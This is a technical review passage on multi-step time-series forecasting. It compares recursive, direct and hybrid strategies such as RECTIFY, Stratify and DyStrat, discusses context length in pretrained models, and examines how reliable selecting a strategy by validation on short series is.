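Longer context improves accuracy, with diminishing returns. In the one-pass models of Yehya and colleagues, increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 past values improved accuracy substantially at every patch size, and doubling it again to 4,096 improved it less. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues extended the context of Chronos-2 from 2,048 to 8,192 values and found the largest gains on GIFT-Eval, where many high-frequency series have long seasonal cycles.

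Chronos-2 can share information among the series it forecasts together, which could make up for missing history in shorter series. In tests, this helped most on a benchmark where most tasks have histories of fewer than 300 values on average. The effect resembles that of pooling, but the model's parameters stay fixed.

None of these experiments varied the output method and the context length together, and even the shortest context in the controlled comparison was 1,024 values. Arithmetic suggests that feedback matters more with short contexts. If a model forecasts 64 steps in 16-step patches, 48 of its inputs in the last run are its own forecasts. These make up 2% of its input with 2,048 observations, but 49% with 50. A pretrained recursive model might therefore do relatively worse on short series, the reverse of the pattern for a model fitted to one series.

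There is also no comparison of output methods by level of innovation or measurement noise. Kim and colleagues came closest, splitting their tasks into three groups by the error of the one-pass forecast. Choosing the block lengths for each forecast cut the error by 0.41% in the easiest group and by about 0.25% in the other two. But the hardest group had fewer long horizons, and a task can be hard for reasons other than noise.

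## Hybrid strategies and choosing between them by validation

In most of the cases so far, the better strategy depended on things a forecaster with one short series cannot see, such as the share of measurement noise or the shape of the true process. The forecaster can combine strategies, so that a wrong guess does less harm, or test them on earlier parts of the series.

### RECTIFY

RECTIFY, by Ben Taieb and Hyndman, corrects a simple recursive forecast at each step with a direct model of its errors:

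1. Fit a simple one-step model to the series.
2. From each past time t, iterate the model to get forecasts for t+1 to t+H.
3. Subtract each forecast from the actual value to get the errors for each step h.
4. For each step, fit a separate model that predicts the error from the values known at time t.
5. To forecast, add the predicted error for step h to the recursive forecast for step h.

Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2012) tested RECTIFY on linear and nonlinear simulated series and on data from the M3 and NN5 competitions. It was always better than, or comparable to, the better of the recursive and direct strategies, so they argued that forecasters no longer need to choose between the two.

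The gain comes from giving the direct model an easier function to estimate. Under the earlier rule of thumb for nearest neighbours, the squared bias is also proportional to the square of the function's curvature. If the recursive forecast accounts for 80% of the curvature, the best K for the remaining errors is 1.9 times as large, and the sum of squared bias and variance falls by 47%. If the recursive forecast accounts for none of it, RECTIFY has about the same error as the direct strategy. If the recursive forecast is exactly right, the correction adds only its own estimation noise, which heavy smoothing keeps small.

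This advantage disappears with linear models fitted by least squares. Suppose the recursive slope for some step is 0.20 and a direct regression gives 0.33. Regressing the recursive errors on the same input and rows gives a slope of 0.13, so the corrected forecast equals the direct forecast. RECTIFY therefore needs a corrector that is regularized or differs from the base model. In their 2014 follow-up, Ben Taieb and Hyndman started from a recursive linear forecast and applied boosting at each step, which adds many small corrections and can be stopped early.

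Later results are less favourable to RECTIFY. *Time-Series Classification for Dynamic Strategies in Multi-Step Forecasting* (Green, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) compared it with other strategies on five data sets, training the models on either 10% or 80% of each series. The table gives the MSE for 20-step forecasts, relative to choosing the best strategy for each forecast in hindsight.

| Data | Recursive, 10% | Direct, 10% | RECTIFY, 10% | Recursive, 80% | Direct, 80% | RECTIFY, 80% |
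|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| ETTh2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| ETTm1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 6.8 | over 10 | over 10 |
| ETTm2 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.9 | over 10 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| PEMS08 (traffic) | 5.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

RECTIFY beat both other strategies in two of the ten comparisons and tied for best in one. In five, its error was at least 47% higher than that of the better strategy. A likely reason is that both stages were neural networks with 100 hidden units, so the base model was not simple and nothing constrained the corrector. The networks also took only the two latest values as inputs.

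Training the corrector on short series is difficult because each step has few errors to learn from. If the base model is flexible, its errors on its own training data are also smaller than its errors on new data. Nixtla's *Rectify Strategy for Multi-Step Forecasts*, the documentation of a current software library, instead uses errors from forecasts made at several past dates. Its example has 8 series and 4 dates, which gives 32 rows per step, but a single series would give only 4. For small samples, the documentation suggests training one corrector for all steps, with the step number as an input.

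### Stratify

*Stratify* (Green, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) generalised RECTIFY by letting both the base and the corrector use any of three strategies: recursive, direct or DirRec. Each also has its own block length, which must divide the horizon. For a 10-step horizon, the possible lengths are 1, 2, 5 and 10. Three strategies with four lengths make 12 settings, but the three with a length of 10 are all the multi-output strategy, which leaves 10 distinct settings. Pairing every base with every corrector gives 100 combinations. An 80-step horizon gives 784.

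On this grid, RECTIFY combines a recursive base with a direct corrector, both using blocks of one step. A plain strategy is a base with no correction.

They tested the grid on 18 data sets, with horizons of 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps, five kinds of model and three random seeds, making 1,080 experiments. Only the simplest neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), covered the whole grid. The other models used recursive strategies for both stages, because a full test would have meant training tens of thousands of Transformers. They reported that the best new combination had a lower error than the best existing strategy in over 84% of experiments.

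| Model | Experiments won by a new combination | Mean error, new ÷ existing | Wins expected if all were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 70% | 0.95 | 86% |
| MLP | 92% | 0.86 | 94% |
| Recurrent network (RNN) | 97% | 0.72 | 86% |
| LSTM | 91% | 0.75 | 86% |
| Transformer | 90% | 0.85 | 86% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the number of entries on each side. There are many more new combinations than existing strategies, so the best new combination would usually win even if all were equally accurate and differed only by luck. Green and colleagues do not describe choosing the winners on separate validation data, so the win rates alone are weak evidence that the new combinations are more accurate.

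The average ranks are better evidence. For all four models other than the MLP, the best-ranked combination paired a base that forecasts the horizon in two halves with a multi-output corrector. With the RNN and LSTM, the four best combinations were significantly better than every existing strategy. No existing strategy was significantly better than another with any model.

The gains may not have come from mixing strategies, though. A two-stage forecast fits a second model to the errors of the first. This is boosting, which often improves a weak model whatever the forecasting strategy. A single-stage model of twice the size would have been a useful comparison. The largest gains also came from networks that had trained badly. On electricity use, the best new combinations of RNNs cut the error by a third but were still 56% worse than always forecasting the average.

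The shortest series, 966 weeks of US flu data, shows the same problem. For all four kinds of network, the best new combination had an error about six to nine times that of forecasting the average. The random forest did beat the average, and a new combination cut its error by 35%. But the test data cover only about 97 weeks, which is too short for two 80-week forecasts that don't overlap.

### Choosing a strategy for each forecast

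The 2024 study that included RECTIFY was mainly about DyStrat, a method that selects a strategy separately for each forecast. DyStrat trains every candidate strategy, then records which one had the lowest error on each training window. A classifier learns to predict that strategy from the recent values, and the forecaster uses the strategy the classifier picks.

On ten data sets, the version with a random-forest classifier beat the best single strategy 94% of the time and cut the MSE by 11% on average. This is a demanding comparison because a forecaster can't know in advance which single strategy will be best. No single strategy was best for more than about 12% of individual forecasts, while the classifiers picked the best one 40% to 58% of the time.

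Kim and colleagues found much smaller gains, of 0.2% to 0.7%, when they trained a network to choose block lengths for a pretrained model. Choosing with a classifier helps less when the underlying models are stronger. DyStrat had more to gain because its candidates were separate networks with two inputs each, and their errors often differed severalfold.

### Testing strategies on one series

Forecasters with a single series can compare strategies by pretending to forecast from several past dates, called forecast origins. With 50 observations and a four-step horizon, the procedure could run as follows:

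1. Fit each strategy to observations 1 to 38 and forecast 39 to 42.
2. Add observation 39, refit everything and forecast 40 to 43.
3. Continue until the origin is observation 46, whose forecast ends at 50. This makes nine origins.
4. Average the squared errors of each strategy, separately for each step as well as overall.
5. Refit the chosen strategy to all 50 observations.

Every choice, including the number of lags, must use only data from before the forecast origin. Nixtla's example breaks this rule. One of the corrector's inputs is the "latest" value of each series, taken from the end of the training data, on or after the days the model is learning to forecast.

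The procedure also slightly favours the recursive strategy, because the validation models are fitted to fewer observations than the final one. In the earlier four-step example with φ = 0.9 and half measurement noise, the large-sample formulas imply that the direct strategy's expected MSE is lower by 0.022 of the series' variance with 38 observations and by 0.037 with 50. Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2015), in *Finite Sample Weighting of Recursive Forecast Errors*, propose a framework for weighting the errors from different origins instead of counting them all equally.

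### Why a few origins reveal little

Nine origins give far less information than nine independent forecasts would. Together they cover 12 outcomes, enough for only three non-overlapping four-step windows, and one unusual month can affect up to four of the forecasts.

The noisy AR(1) shows how much this matters. Suppose the forecaster even knew the long-run slopes of both strategies, which differ by 0.287. If y is the latest deviation from the average and u is the direct forecast's error, the recursive squared error exceeds the direct one by

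2 × 0.287·y·u + 0.287²·y².

This difference averages 0.082 but has a standard deviation of 0.55, because y and u are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign. The table gives the chance that validation picks the direct strategy, calculated with a normal approximation that accounts for the overlap.

| Origins | Equivalent number of independent forecasts | Chance of picking the better strategy |
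|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 61% |
| 24 | 8 | 66% |
| 50 | 14 | 71% |
| 100 | 27 | 78% |
| 280 | 74 | 90% |

With nine origins, validation picks the more accurate strategy only slightly more often than a coin toss would. It would need about 280 origins to pick correctly 90% of the time, more than five times the length of the series.

Pooling validation results from similar series can supply the missing evidence. With 30 independent series of this kind and nine origins for each, the chance of picking the better strategy for the group would be about 94%. This may be one reason Ben Taieb and colleagues, in their experiment on 111 NN5 series, found the same ranking of strategies in validation as in the competition period.

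The more strategies are compared, the more the winner's validation score tends to overstate its accuracy. If the strategies are equally accurate and each score has an independent standard error of 10%, the best of two will look on average about 6% better than it is, the best of 10 about 15% better, and the best of 100 about 25% better. The scores of similar strategies are correlated, which reduces the effect, but searching the whole Stratify grid on 50 observations would still mostly find combinations that scored well by chance.

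### Picking, averaging or defaulting to recursive

Averaging the recursive and direct forecasts needs no validation data. With linear models, it is the same as applying half of RECTIFY's correction. The next table compares averaging with the alternatives for four-step forecasts from one-lag models, on an AR(1) with φ = 0.9. Each entry shows how far the MSE exceeds that of the best possible one-lag forecast. For the last column, the forecaster holds out a quarter of the series and uses the method that forecasts that quarter best.

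| Series | T | Always recursive | Always direct | Average of both | Winner in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half measurement noise | 50 | 9.8% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| | 100 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| | 400 | 9.3% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact readings | 50 | 5.7% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| | 100 | 2.8% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| | 400 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

(The figures use large-sample formulas. The last column uses the chances of a correct choice calculated above for the noisy series, treats the choice as a coin toss for exact readings, and ignores any link between the validation result and the accuracy of the fitted slopes.)

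With 50 observations, averaging the forecasts gives an error 0.3 percentage points higher than the recursive strategy when the readings are exact, and 5.1 points lower when they are noisy. Averaging is more accurate than choosing one strategy by validation in every row except the noisy series of 400 observations, where the two tie and always using the direct strategy is more accurate than both.

The recursive strategy takes the least computation and is a reasonable default when the forecaster has good reason to think that the readings are accurate and the model is about right. Adding lags makes this default safer on noisy series, as in the earlier example, and leaves less error for averaging to reduce.

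There are options between averaging forecasts and picking a winner. *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*, a study of 49 methods for forecasting macroeconomic series, considered equal weights, the median forecast, weights inversely proportional to past MSE, and using only the method with the lowest past MSE. In the noisy example, weighting inversely to the long-run MSEs of 0.975 and 0.892 would give weights of 48% and 52%, almost the same as a simple average. Averages help most when the methods' errors differ, as Petropoulos and colleagues point out and the M5 totals showed.

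### Selection by series length and by noise

DyStrat is the closest existing test of how series length affects strategy selection. Green and colleagues trained on 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of each series. They reported that selecting a strategy for each forecast cut the error relative to the best single strategy by 9% with the smallest share and 18% with the largest. The best single strategy also changed with length. On ETTh2, it was RECTIFY with 10% of the data and direct forecasting in blocks of ten steps with 80%. But 10% of the shortest series in that comparison is 1,742 observations, so the results are weak evidence about series of 50 or 400.

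The closest test of how noise affects the choice of strategy is a 2025 study by Green and colleagues, who call the question underexplored. They compared their formulas for the error floors at steps 1 and 2 and checked whether the comparison predicted the more accurate strategy in simulations. It did for most processes, but less reliably when measurement noise was large relative to innovation noise. The comparison also uses the true coefficients and both noise variances, which a forecaster with a short series would have to estimate.
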